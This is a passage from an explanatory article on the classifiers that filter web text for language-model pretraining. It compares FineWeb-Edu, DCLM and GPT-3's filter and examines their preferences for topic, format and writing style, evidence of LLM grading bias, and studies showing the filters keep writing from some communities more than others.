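| Tweets, African American subset | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter changed what the base model learned to predict. Register can't explain all of the change, because predictions for the two groups of Wikipedia articles changed in opposite directions even though the groups share a register. Topic is the likelier reason for that difference. In a comparison of 50,000 pages from each corpus, FineWeb-Edu had proportionally more pages about education and history and fewer about entertainment, business and travel. The much worse predictions for tweets could reflect topic, register and dialect together.

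### Answers as the reference text

DCLM-Baseline came out of a benchmark for training data, described in *DataComp-LM*. Its developers fixed the model architecture and training recipe at each of several sizes, so that researchers could compare corpora without other differences affecting the results. They provided a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and left out anything collected after 2022 to avoid large amounts of text from language models.

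Their quality classifier uses fastText, a software library for classifying text quickly. It learns a list of numbers, or vector, for every word and every pair of neighboring words, averages these vectors over the page and applies logistic regression:

log(s / (1 − s)) = b + w · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Here s is the score, v₁ to v_N are the vectors for the page's words and word pairs, and w is a vector of weights. Because the vectors are averaged, the score depends on the proportions of different words and pairs. The GPT-3 filter adds up raw counts, so repeating a whole page would push its score further from the middle. Including word pairs captures a little word order, and it raised the resulting model's average benchmark score by one point.

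The training set had 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negative examples were random web pages that had already passed rule-based filters and deduplication, so the classifier had to separate the positive examples from fairly clean pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for post-training, most of them written by language models such as GPT-4. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

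Each ELI5 example pairs a question with its highest-voted answer. The developers required the answer to have a score of at least 5 and the thread to have at least three comments. If two answers tied, they took the longer one. Reddit users also helped set the standard for GPT-3, but there they voted for links to pages rather than for the explanation itself, as they do in ELI5.

The developers compared this reference text with older choices. For each reference text, they kept the top-scoring 10% of pages and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. To help make the comparison fair, they deleted the section titles "See Also" and "References" from the Wikipedia examples, because 90% of articles contain at least one of them and the classifier might have learned to rely on the titles instead of the content.

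The Core score in the results is the average score on 22 tasks. Each task's score is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so guessing gives 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. For instance, 50% accuracy on a test with four options becomes 33%.

| Reference text | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0% | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5% | 24.4% |
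| Wikipedia | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| No quality classifier | 38.3% | 25.4% |

The last row comes from a different experiment at the same size and learning rate. It suggests that all three older standards gave worse Core results than using no quality classifier. That would fit Gao's earlier finding that strict filtering for resemblance to OpenWebText2 can harm a model. But the developers concede that they couldn't sufficiently explore how much results vary between identical runs, so the smaller gaps may not be real. The MMLU scores are mostly too close to guessing to be useful. With better training settings, MMLU showed a much clearer difference, with 25.5% without the new classifier and 38.3% with it.

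The comparison doesn't show why answers made a better reference text, because OpenHermes and ELI5 differ from Wikipedia in subject, format, tone and authorship. The developers chose the mix for its format and its wide range of topics, and either could explain its success.

Keeping the top 10% also worked better than keeping the top 15% or 20%, which gave Core scores of 39.8% and 38.7%. The final corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool, although rule-based filtering and deduplication account for much of that reduction.

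Adding Wikipedia, books and other traditional sources to this corpus didn't help. In a test with smaller models, making these sources a third of the data raised the Core score by 2.2 points when the rest came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from DCLM-Baseline. Adding only the Wikipedia articles that the classifier scored highest didn't help either, so by these benchmarks, web pages that resemble answers were more useful than encyclopedia articles.

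DCLM-Baseline also did better than FineWeb-Edu in the developers' own tests. After about 280 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The developers normally checked which answer letter, such as A or B, the model gave the highest probability. But when they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, the two models performed similarly. DCLM-Baseline's advantage may therefore lie partly in handling the multiple-choice format.

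### People and benchmarks disagree about good pages

The DCLM developers also tested whether people would choose the same pages. They had 16 AI graduate students and professors label 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. The instructions encouraged the labelers to look at the benchmark tasks and consider whether a page would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish. The examples included a recipe for noodles with mushrooms, labeled good, and a notice giving a prayer line's phone number, labeled bad. Three people labeled each page, and the majority decided. Agreement between labelers averaged 71%, and all three agreed on 281 pages.

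The developers then compared these labels with the scores from various filters using ROC-AUC, the probability that a random good page scores higher than a random bad one, so 50% is no better than chance. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both reached about 73%. AskLLM, which prompts an assistant model to decide whether a page is suitable for training, matched the human labels much better, at about 82%. But the model trained on its selection had a Core score of about 28.5%, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31%.

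The developers conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and they suggest that people might pick too narrow a range of pages. But the test is limited because ROC-AUC depends on how a filter ranks all pages, while these filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter could rank mediocre and terrible pages badly and still select the top pages very well. A sample of 499 pages also includes only about 75 from the top 15%.

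The result also depends on measuring success by benchmark scores. Someone who values a moving personal essay is not wrong because the essay fails to improve a model's science score. The test shows that "quality" in these filters has come to mean usefulness for a set of benchmarks, and that pages people consider good are not always useful in that sense.

### Who sets the standard

| Filter | Source of the standard | Who judged it |
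|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked on Reddit | Wikipedia's editors, publishers and Reddit voters |
| FineWeb-Edu | A rubric from the corpus's developers | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, page by page |
| DCLM | Answers from language models and Reddit users | Reddit voters, for the ELI5 half |

Benchmark results determined the final choices in the two newer designs. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of results, and the DCLM developers chose OpenHermes and ELI5 over Wikipedia for the same reason. Wikipedia would presumably have remained the standard if it had produced the best scores.

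Unlike an encyclopedia article, the reference text in OpenHermes and ELI5 is written in response to a request, usually by someone who knows more than the person asking. The classifier is therefore likely to give higher scores to text with "you", informal comparisons and step-by-step advice than a classifier based on Wikipedia would. It may give lower scores to a diary entry or an argument between friends, where nobody is explaining anything. The reply about the burn could score high or low, since it gives direct advice but lacks the question, which every ELI5 example includes.

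OpenHermes adds prose written by finished assistants, which no earlier reference text contained. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to answer in a certain manner, and the classifier may learn to score that manner highly. If it does, post-training and filtering are no longer fully separate explanations for a new assistant's tone, because an older assistant's post-training has influenced the filter.

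GPT-4's influence is indirect, because the new model doesn't train on GPT-4's answers at this stage. With DCLM, it trains on web pages from 2022 or earlier, nearly all of which people must have written. The classifier can only favor pages that happen to be written a little like GPT-4's answers.

That changes when developers apply such a classifier to newer crawls. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve", "it's important to note" and "rich tapestry", in successive Common Crawl snapshots. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. People use these phrases too, so the count is only a rough indicator of assistant-written text. But if recent crawls do contain more of that text, a classifier trained on assistants' answers could select it directly.

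FineWeb-Edu has a similar lineage, although the model behind it, Llama 3, graded pages instead of writing prose. Meta used Llama 2 to help build the text-quality classifiers for Llama 3's training data, according to a Meta passage that Hugging Face quotes. If Llama 2 slightly favored tidy expository prose, that bias could have passed through both rounds of selection, but nobody has shown that it did.

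The DCLM developers tested a related worry, that filtering the pretraining data with OpenHermes might reduce the benefit of post-training on it. After they trained their 7-billion-parameter base model on OpenHermes, a judge preferred its answers to those of a comparison model 13.8% of the time, with a correction for length. The rate for Mistral-7B after the same post-training was 15.4%. The model trained on filtered data could therefore still become a competent assistant. The test didn't measure tone, so it doesn't show whether the filter had already moved the base model toward an assistant's way of writing.

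### Current use

Developers have used these classifiers directly and as templates for new ones. *DataComp-LM* names Nemotron-CC, a later web corpus, and OLMo 2, a family of open models, among the projects that built on its benchmark or methods. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, describes experiments with both classifiers on web text for mid-training, a late phase of training on more selective data. It describes the FineWeb-Edu score as a measure of "academic topics and polished content", which puts more weight on presentation than the original rubric does. With the DCLM classifier, the developers kept every page that had more than about a 3.3% predicted probability of belonging to the reference text, which amounted to 65.6% of the web subset. Developers use these scores to rank pages, so the absolute values matter little.

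Others combine the two standards. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DCLM classifier alongside a second fastText classifier, whose positive examples are synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as highly educational. The MiniCPM4 developers trained a single classifier on positive examples that include pages a language model graded highly, OpenHermes, ELI5, real educational materials and textbook-style text from language models. They admitted a set of examples only if adding it to the last part of a small model's training improved benchmark results. After the first round, they also trained the classifier on pages it had labeled itself, which could amplify any preference it already had.

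Their corpus, UltraFineWeb, averaged 45.9% on nine English benchmarks, compared with 44.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3% for FineWeb. It also avoided most of FineWeb-Edu's losses and scored higher than both on CommonSenseQA, at 36.5%. A wider reference text may therefore preserve more everyday knowledge, although the iterative training could also have contributed. fastText is also popular because it needs little computing power. *MiniCPM4* estimates that it can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors and no graphics chips.

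The approach has spread beyond English. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, filtered web text in 20 languages, with a separate classifier for each. Their positive examples include people's conversations with assistants, prompts with written answers, and multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. In their tests, a model trained on filtered text could match the MMLU score of the unfiltered baseline with as little as 15% of the training tokens. Some of the positive examples came from MMLU itself, which ties the filter's standard of quality to the benchmark more directly than is usual. Messmer and colleagues didn't train the language model on those questions, but they acknowledge that the filter might select pages that contain them, and they tested for this.

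Some recent developers sort pages into quality tiers instead of simply keeping or discarding each one. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fastText quality classifier that sorts pages into 20 tiers within each of 24 topics. A page about sport is therefore ranked only against other pages about sport, which should reduce the classifier's effect on the mix of topics. The developers didn't divide the pages by format, so a forum thread about football is still ranked against a newspaper article about it.

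The developers can then repeat pages from the higher tiers during training, a method they call quality-aware upsampling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts the same framework and uses the DCLM classifier as the baseline for judging newer ones. Repetition can considerably increase a classifier's effect on the training data. For example, if pages in each of 20 tiers appeared 20% more often than pages in the tier below, a page in the top tier would appear about 32 times as often as a page in the bottom tier, even though the filter had discarded neither.

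Much less is known about closed models. Penedo and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets, even when they let anyone download the model. Microsoft's paper on Phi-3 briefly mentions web data filtered by "educational level", and Meta's announcement of Llama 3 briefly mentions classifiers built with Llama 2. According to Hugging Face, neither company had released its classifiers or the filtered data.

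## What the scores respond to: topic, format and manner of writing

A page can get a high quality score because of its topic, its format or its manner of writing, meaning the wording and stance that could change while the facts stayed the same. On real pages, particular topics, formats and manners of writing usually occur together. An encyclopedia entry on burns, for example, is an impersonal reference article about health, and any of these traits could explain why a filter keeps it.

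Researchers can measure the effects of topic and format by sorting pages into categories and comparing how much of each category the filter keeps. Measuring the effect of manner requires rewriting a page without changing its information and comparing the scores of the two versions.

### Sorting pages by topic and format

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats, then labelled every page in a 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl with one of each. They had applied rule-based filters and deduplication to the corpus, but no quality classifier.

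The researchers based the categories on existing web directories. They then had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large assistant model from Meta, label sample pages, and revised the categories after checking the results. The model had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, so the researchers merged the two. They kept a separate format for sites such as Stack Exchange, where each page has an explicit question and answers.

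Llama labeled each page using the page's text and web address, the 24 category descriptions and five worked examples of difficult cases. The researchers shuffled the descriptions each time so that the model wouldn't favor a category for its place in the list. Labeling the whole corpus this way would have been too expensive, so they trained a model of 140 million parameters to imitate Llama, first on a million labels from a small version of Llama and then on 80,000 from the large one.

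On pages where Llama, the large model, was at least 75% confident, the small model chose the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. Llama was that confident on 86% of pages for topic but only 79% for format, so the format labels are probably somewhat less reliable.

Topic and format were nearly independent. Their normalized mutual information, which ranges from 0 when one label gives no information about the other to 1 when one determines the other, was about 0.10. Some pairs often occur together, such as documentation and software development, but a filter's preference for certain topics is unlikely to fully explain its effect on formats.

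Format is harder to separate from manner. The prompt instructs Llama to consider a page's "style, purpose and origin", and the description of a "knowledge article" specifies an objective and neutral style. A filter that prefers knowledge articles to personal blogs may therefore be responding partly to manner, even though the preference appears in the figures for format.

### Which categories each filter keeps

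Wettig and colleagues scored the corpus with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and, separately, with DCLM's. Each time they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. If a category makes up a share p of the corpus and a share q of the kept text, then

retention rate = 15% × q / p

Knowledge articles, for example, made up 3.6% of the corpus and 15.2% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected, which gives a retention rate of 63%. The rates below are calculated in the same way from the paper's figures, and are approximate because those figures are rounded.

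| Format | Share of corpus | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Kept by DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 63% | 29% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 54% | 27% |
| Essays, memoirs and other professional nonfiction | 6.6% | 31% | 25% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 28% | 21% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 22% | 48% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 11% | 17% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 10% | 43% |
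| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 8% | 22% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 5% | 4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 2% | 10% |

Both classifiers discard nearly all product pages, but they differ greatly on conversational and personal writing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps knowledge articles at about six times the rate of personal blogs, while DCLM's keeps them at less than twice the rate. DCLM's classifier also keeps comment sections at an above-average rate, so not all quality filters remove informal writing.

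The three texts about burns share a topic, health. If each were typical of its format, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would strongly favor the encyclopedia entry over the forum reply and the blog post, while DCLM's would treat them more evenly. But personal blogs remained the largest format after FineWeb-Edu's filtering, with 16.2% of the text, so a model trained on that selection would still be trained on many texts in which people write about themselves.

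DCLM retains a surprisingly high share of stories, poems and song lyrics, given that its reference text consists of answers and explanations. One possible reason is that so many random web pages are product pages or lists of links that connected prose of almost any kind may stand out.

The classifiers also differ on topics. FineWeb-Edu's classifier multiplied the share of history by 4.0, of science and technology by 3.8 and of health by 2.2. It cut entertainment, sports and games to about a fifth of their original shares. DCLM's classifier doubled the share of science and technology, but it also increased the share of games by half and raised entertainment slightly. It cut fashion and travel the most relative to their original shares.

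*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports a similar concentration in the published FineWeb-Edu corpus. The researchers sampled 50 million documents from each of several corpora and sorted them into 26 topics, using a small model trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Science made up 19.01% of FineWeb-Edu and health 17.59%. The three largest topics together accounted for 48.2%, compared with 26.5% in the researchers' own corpus.

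They also calculated the entropy of each corpus's topics, which is higher when documents are spread more evenly:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of documents on topic i. H is easier to interpret as 2^H, the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy.

| Corpus | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.44 bits | 21.7 |
| DCLM | 4.31 bits | 19.8 |
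| FineWeb-Edu | 3.73 bits | 13.3 |

Li and colleagues and Wettig and colleagues both found that the educational filter favors science and health, although they used different categories and labeling models. This agreement matters because Li and colleagues were promoting a more varied corpus and so had an interest in showing that FineWeb-Edu was narrow. DCLM barely narrowed the range of topics. When Li and colleagues divided the documents into 105 finer categories, DCLM's topics were spread more evenly than Common Crawl's.

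FineWeb-Edu also had less varied wording. Its sample contained 3.2 million distinct word sequences, compared with 4.7 million in a DCLM sample of similar length. Either a narrower range of topics or a more uniform manner of writing would lower the count, so the difference could come from one or both.

### Keeping the proportions but not the pages

A filter changes the mix of categories and also picks particular pages within each one. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues recorded the proportions of topics and formats that a classifier had selected, then built a new training set with the same proportions by drawing pages at random within each category. If the classifier had raised the share of knowledge articles about health, the new set contained just as many of them, but they were chosen at random instead of for their high scores.

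They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens from each set and tested them on nine benchmarks. The share of a filter's benefit that the proportions reproduce is

share reproduced = (substitute − baseline) / (filter − baseline)

where each term is a benchmark score and the baseline is a model trained on randomly chosen pages. The percentages in brackets show this share, as the paper calculated it.

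| Training data | Average, FineWeb-Edu's classifier | MMLU, FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Average, DCLM's classifier | MMLU, DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | 30.3 | 51.6 | 30.3 |
| Same topics | 52.4 (29%) | 32.5 (55%) | 51.8 (9%) | 31.5 (41%) |
| Same formats | 52.5 (33%) | 32.8 (63%) | 52.0 (16%) | 31.4 (35%) |
| Same topics and formats | 53.8 (84%) | 33.2 (73%) | 52.8 (35%) | 32.0 (56%) |
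| The filter's own pages | 54.2 | 34.3 | 55.1 | 33.4 |

The proportions reproduced most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only about a third of DCLM's average gain. By these benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu's classifier works largely by changing which kinds of pages the model is trained on, while DCLM's depends more on which pages it picks within each kind.

The percentages are uncertain because the gains are small. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average by 2.6 points, so an error of half a point in the substitute's score would change the share reproduced by 19 percentage points. Such errors may explain why topics and formats together reproduced 84% of the gain, when topics alone reproduced 29% and formats alone 33%. Particular combinations, such as academic writing about science, may also be more useful than either label alone would suggest.

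The benchmarks also understate how much the filters changed the text. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity (lower is better) on pages held out from the unfiltered corpus. It was 12.1 for the baseline, 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 12.9 with randomly chosen pages in the same proportions. Matching the proportions therefore reproduced 84% of the average benchmark gain but less than a third of the increase in perplexity. For DCLM, perplexity rose to 14.0 with the filter and 12.5 with matched proportions, so matching reproduced about a fifth of the increase.

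So within the categories, both classifiers must be selecting pages quite unlike the typical ones. Manner of writing could be part of the reason, but the labels are broad enough to leave several others. Within health, for example, a classifier could prefer pages about vaccines to pages about gyms. Wettig and colleagues suggest that misspellings and factual errors may also matter. Whatever the classifiers respond to, it raises benchmark scores. When each chose pages within the same fixed mix of topics and formats, the resulting models scored about 1.5 points higher on average than a model trained on random pages from that mix.

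*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, tested how quality classifiers rank benchmark questions that end up in a web corpus. DCLM's classifier placed every sample from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the top 5% of documents. MMLU covers many subjects, so a preference for one subject can't explain this. The format may explain it, since both the samples and the classifier's reference text consist of questions and answers.

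A preference for that structure could account for some of the benefit that the 24 formats do not capture, but it could also inflate the benefit. *Gaperon* points out that a filter that keeps only the top 5% of documents would make any leaked benchmark questions about 20 times as common in the training data. A model might then score higher because it had trained on the questions. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the samples highly, but less consistently.

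### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

The substitution test does not separate manner of writing from everything else that varies within a category. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, by Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz, tests manner more directly. The researchers had the assistant model Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, each in the style of a Wikipedia article.

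The instructions required Qwen to keep every fact, even minor ones, and to add nothing. Names, dates and places had to stay the same, and the length could change by no more than 10%. The length limit helps keep length from affecting the scores, since the Apple study of quality filtering found a classifier that favored shorter pages.

The researchers then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones that Nvidia trained on grades from other language models, Mixtral and Nemotron. All three predict educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.

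| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| Nvidia, Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

The agreement among the three classifiers is weaker evidence because they all use the same embedding model to turn a page into numbers. If that model represents Wikipedia-style text in an unusual way, it could distort all three sets of scores.

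A higher score changes the corpus only if it moves a page across the threshold. With a threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu's classifier accepted 6% of the rewritten pages after giving their originals 2 or less. The figure was over 7% for the classifier with Mixtral's grades and 5% for the one with Nemotron's. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results give 6%.

A different way of counting wouldn't explain why the abstract's figure is higher. If the 6% referred only to pages whose originals scored 2 or less, those pages would make up an even smaller share of the full sample. The abstract may have used the Mixtral figure by mistake, so 6% is the safer number. Even 6% is a substantial effect for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb.

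The researchers checked whether the effect depended on subject by repeating the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on a sample of 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Average scores rose in every area, and a change of subject can't explain these increases because they occurred within each area. Science pages scored among the highest, consistent with the figures for topic.

Three examples in the paper show how much the effect can vary:

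| Page | Original score | Score in Wikipedia style |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips in it | 0.52 | 2.76 |
| A blogger's haiku, with an invitation to reply in verse | −0.04 | 1.79 |
| A description of a classroom activity on binary code | 4.17 | 4.15 |

Qwen changed "I" to "a user" in the tea drinker's review and added a heading. A child would learn no more from the new version than from the original, but its score, after rounding, would pass FineWeb-Edu's filter as educational. Qwen left the haiku unchanged but replaced the chatty invitation around it, which included a "lol", with a third-person account of what the author enjoys. The classroom activity was already fairly formal and scored high, so its score had little room to rise.

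These are individual examples, and the first two increases were much larger than the average. But the tea review's educational content does not easily explain why its score rose by more than two points.

### What else the rewriting may have changed

The versions may have differed in more than style. Web pages often contain leftover menus and advertisements, and Qwen could have dropped these while keeping all the facts. The classifiers' embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens, so removing a menu from the top of a long page would also let more of the main text fit within that limit. Part of the increase might therefore be a reasonable response to a cleaner page.

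Rewriting can also make a page clearer. Readers of the original tea review have to infer its subject, which the rewritten version states in a new heading. Qwen sometimes went further than its instructions allowed, as when it ended the binary-code page with an extra sentence recommending the activity to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and that their figures are approximate.

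A third possibility is that the classifiers favor prose written by language models, whatever its register. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama's grades, and Llama might give higher grades to the kind of text that it and similar models produce. A classifier with synthetic text among its positive examples, such as *GneissWeb*'s, could learn this preference more directly. Qwen wrote all the Wikipedia-style pages, while people presumably wrote most of the originals, so the test can't separate a preference for encyclopedic writing from one for model-written text.

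The researchers also examined whether the problem began with the classifier's training grades. Master's students graded 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's original rubric, with three students per page. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a close relative of the model that graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers conclude that much of the classifier's weakness comes from Llama's generous grading.

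The 0.77-point gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. Some of the gap could also reflect random error in Llama's grades. The researchers sampled evenly across those grades, so high grades were much more common in the sample than on the web. When most pages deserve low grades, an unusually high grade is more likely to be a mistake, and another grader will tend to give the page a lower one.

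To show that Llama prefers a certain style, a study would have to find a larger gap between Llama's scores and the students' for pages in an encyclopedic register than for equally informative pages in a casual one. A difference in strictness, even if real, wouldn't show this, because a grader who adds 0.77 points to every page raises polished and rough pages equally.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* that manner of writing can influence a model's grades. They wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of each: one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalize writing style or informal language.

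| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the changes mostly had little or no effect. A grader can check whether x = 4 however the student writes it, but an essay has no single correct answer to check. Most web pages are closer to essays, so a model that grades them for educational value may also be influenced by style. FineWeb-Edu's rubric doesn't even include an instruction to ignore style.

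The study is small, with 20 essays per condition, and the human reference grades were given per question, not for each altered version. Some of the informal essays may have lost precision as well as formality. But the researchers wrote the formal answers themselves, so a preference for model-written text is a less likely explanation for the penalty here than in the Wikipedia test.

In Li and colleagues' annotated documents, scores for educational value and writing quality had a correlation of only 0.17, which suggests that polished prose has a limited influence on educational scores. The correlation doesn't rule out a preference for a formal register, however, because the writing score mainly covered spelling, grammar and punctuation, and a casual blog post can have perfect punctuation.

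Together, the experiments make it likely that manner affects the scores of educational classifiers. They don't establish how much of the 0.30-point increase for FineWeb-Edu comes from manner rather than the other changes.

### An experiment that would isolate manner

Measuring style and content in existing pages and adjusting for one of them statistically would take less work, but it is unreliable. *Content vs. Form* (2026), a study of why essay scores differ by students' socioeconomic background, explains that the two are closely linked in real writing. A long list of style measures will absorb some differences in content, while a short list will miss some differences in style. For instance, the number of times "I" appears on a page partly reflects its style, but also whether the writer is describing a personal experience.

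Rewriting is therefore the better approach, but the experiment needs more versions of each page:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A person or program removes menus and advertisements but leaves the sentences alone |
| C | A language model rewrites version B in the page's own register |
| D | The same model rewrites version B in the style of Wikipedia |

In version C, the tea review would still be a chatty first-person review, but Qwen would have written it. If s is the classifier's score, the total increase can be divided into three parts:

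s(D) − s(A) = [s(B) − s(A)] + [s(C) − s(B)] + [s(D) − s(C)]

The first part is the effect of removing clutter. The second includes any preference for model-written prose and any benefit from clearer explanation. The last part is the effect of changing register, provided that versions C and D are equally clear and contain the same facts. People who didn't know the experiment's purpose could check both the clarity and the facts.

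If the average scores for A, B, C and D were 1.19, 1.25, 1.42 and 1.49, register would account for only 0.07 of the 0.30-point increase. If they were 1.19, 1.21, 1.24 and 1.49, register would account for 0.25. The published result is compatible with either set of numbers because it includes only A and D.

Another check would be to rewrite in the opposite direction, using a model to turn real Wikipedia articles into casual forum replies that keep the information. If the classifier mainly preferred model-written prose, the scores should stay level or rise. If the scores fell even though the replies were still clear, that would suggest the classifier responds to register. A smaller test in which people wrote both versions would remove the influence of model-written prose.

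The Wikipedia test covered only classifiers trained on educational grades, so it should be repeated with DCLM's classifier. Because that classifier's reference text consists of answers, Wikipedia style might lower its scores, while rewriting a page as a friendly answer to a question might raise them. The classifier's high retention rate for question-and-answer forums fits this prediction, but forum pages differ from encyclopedia articles in much more than manner of writing.

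## Whose writing scores as high quality

A quality classifier scores a page from its text alone, so the same article would get the same score whoever posted it. But people in different places, jobs and communities tend to write about different topics, at different lengths and in different styles. A classifier whose scores depend on these features can therefore keep one group's pages more often than another's.

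Researchers have measured such differences for American school newspapers, for websites whose creators describe themselves, and for African American Language. The newspaper and website studies predate FineWeb-Edu and DCLM and tested quality classifiers with older designs, such as those for GPT-3 and LLaMA, so their numbers may not apply to the newer classifiers.

### School newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues looked for writing from many kinds of places but one kind of publication. They collected articles published from 2010 to 2019 by US high-school newspapers whose websites used the same template. After dropping schools with fewer than 100 articles, they had 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state. They used each school's location to look up census data on its surroundings.

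They trained their replica of the GPT-3 filter to distinguish equal samples of Wikipedia, OpenWebText and the book collection Books3 from raw Common Crawl. The replica counted pairs of neighboring words as well as single words, so it isn't an exact copy of OpenAI's classifier. The articles' scores covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A jokey interview with a graduating student scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's choice of the football player Colin Kaepernick for an ad campaign scored 0.99.

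The researchers ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how the score changes with each feature when the other measured features stay the same. A point here is 0.01 on the classifier's scale.

| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the election, compared with food | +35 points |
| About sports, compared with food | +25 points |
| About music, compared with food | +11 points |
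| About Christmas and other holidays, compared with food | −6 points |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5 points |
| Twice as long | +9 points |

In these articles, pronouns such as "I" and "you" were associated with lower scores, although the books in GPT-3's reference text could have given "I" a positive weight. The measure records only whether such a pronoun appears at all, and articles without one probably differ from the rest in other ways. The effect is also much smaller than that of topic. All the features together explained about a third of the variation in scores.

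A 5-point difference can still matter. Under OpenAI's retention formula, (2 − s)^−9, a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 cuts an article's chance of being kept by about a quarter, from 2.6% to 1.9%. Doubling the length of an article that starts at 0.50 would raise the chance to about 4.5%.

For the analysis of places, the researchers averaged the scores of each school's articles. They had enough data for 968 schools. Any one of the following differences went with an average score about 1 point higher:

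- a county with an urban share of the population 14 percentage points larger
- a ZIP code where the share of adults with a college degree was 17 points larger
- home values twice as high
- a school with four times as many students

Public schools also scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Each effect is modest, but they can add up. Take two invented public schools. One has 250 students, in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% of nearby adults have degrees and the median home is worth $100,000. The other has 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and the median home is worth $800,000. Both enrollment and home values double three times between the first school and the second, so the regression predicts a gap of

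0.069 × 0.80 + 0.059 × 0.45 + 0.010 × 3 + 0.006 × 3 ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. An article that dropped from 0.50 to 0.37 would be less than half as likely to survive OpenAI's rule. That doesn't mean the rural school would lose half its articles. The retention curve is steep near the top, so most of what survives from any school would be its highest-scoring articles, and an average says little about those.

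In the regression, these features account for 14% of the variation in schools' scores (R² = 0.14), so schools with very similar surroundings can score quite differently.

The features are also hard to separate. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial makeup of each school, home values lost statistical significance. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, both home values and the rural share lost significance. Local education levels and school size remained significant in both versions. The researchers left votes out of their main model because they found wealth and geography more plausible causes of differences in student writing than parents' politics. That's a reasonable judgment, but the data can't confirm it. The census figures also describe the neighborhood, not the students who wrote the articles.

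### Other ideas of good writing

Wealthier, better-educated areas may produce better student writing, in which case the filter would be working as intended. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with three human standards: fact-checkers' ratings of news outlets, grades on English exams, and Pulitzer Prizes.

The quality classifier's scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and 7,700 from outlets they consider unreliable. It gave a score of 0.93 to an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people. This is unsurprising because the classifier only counts words and word pairs.

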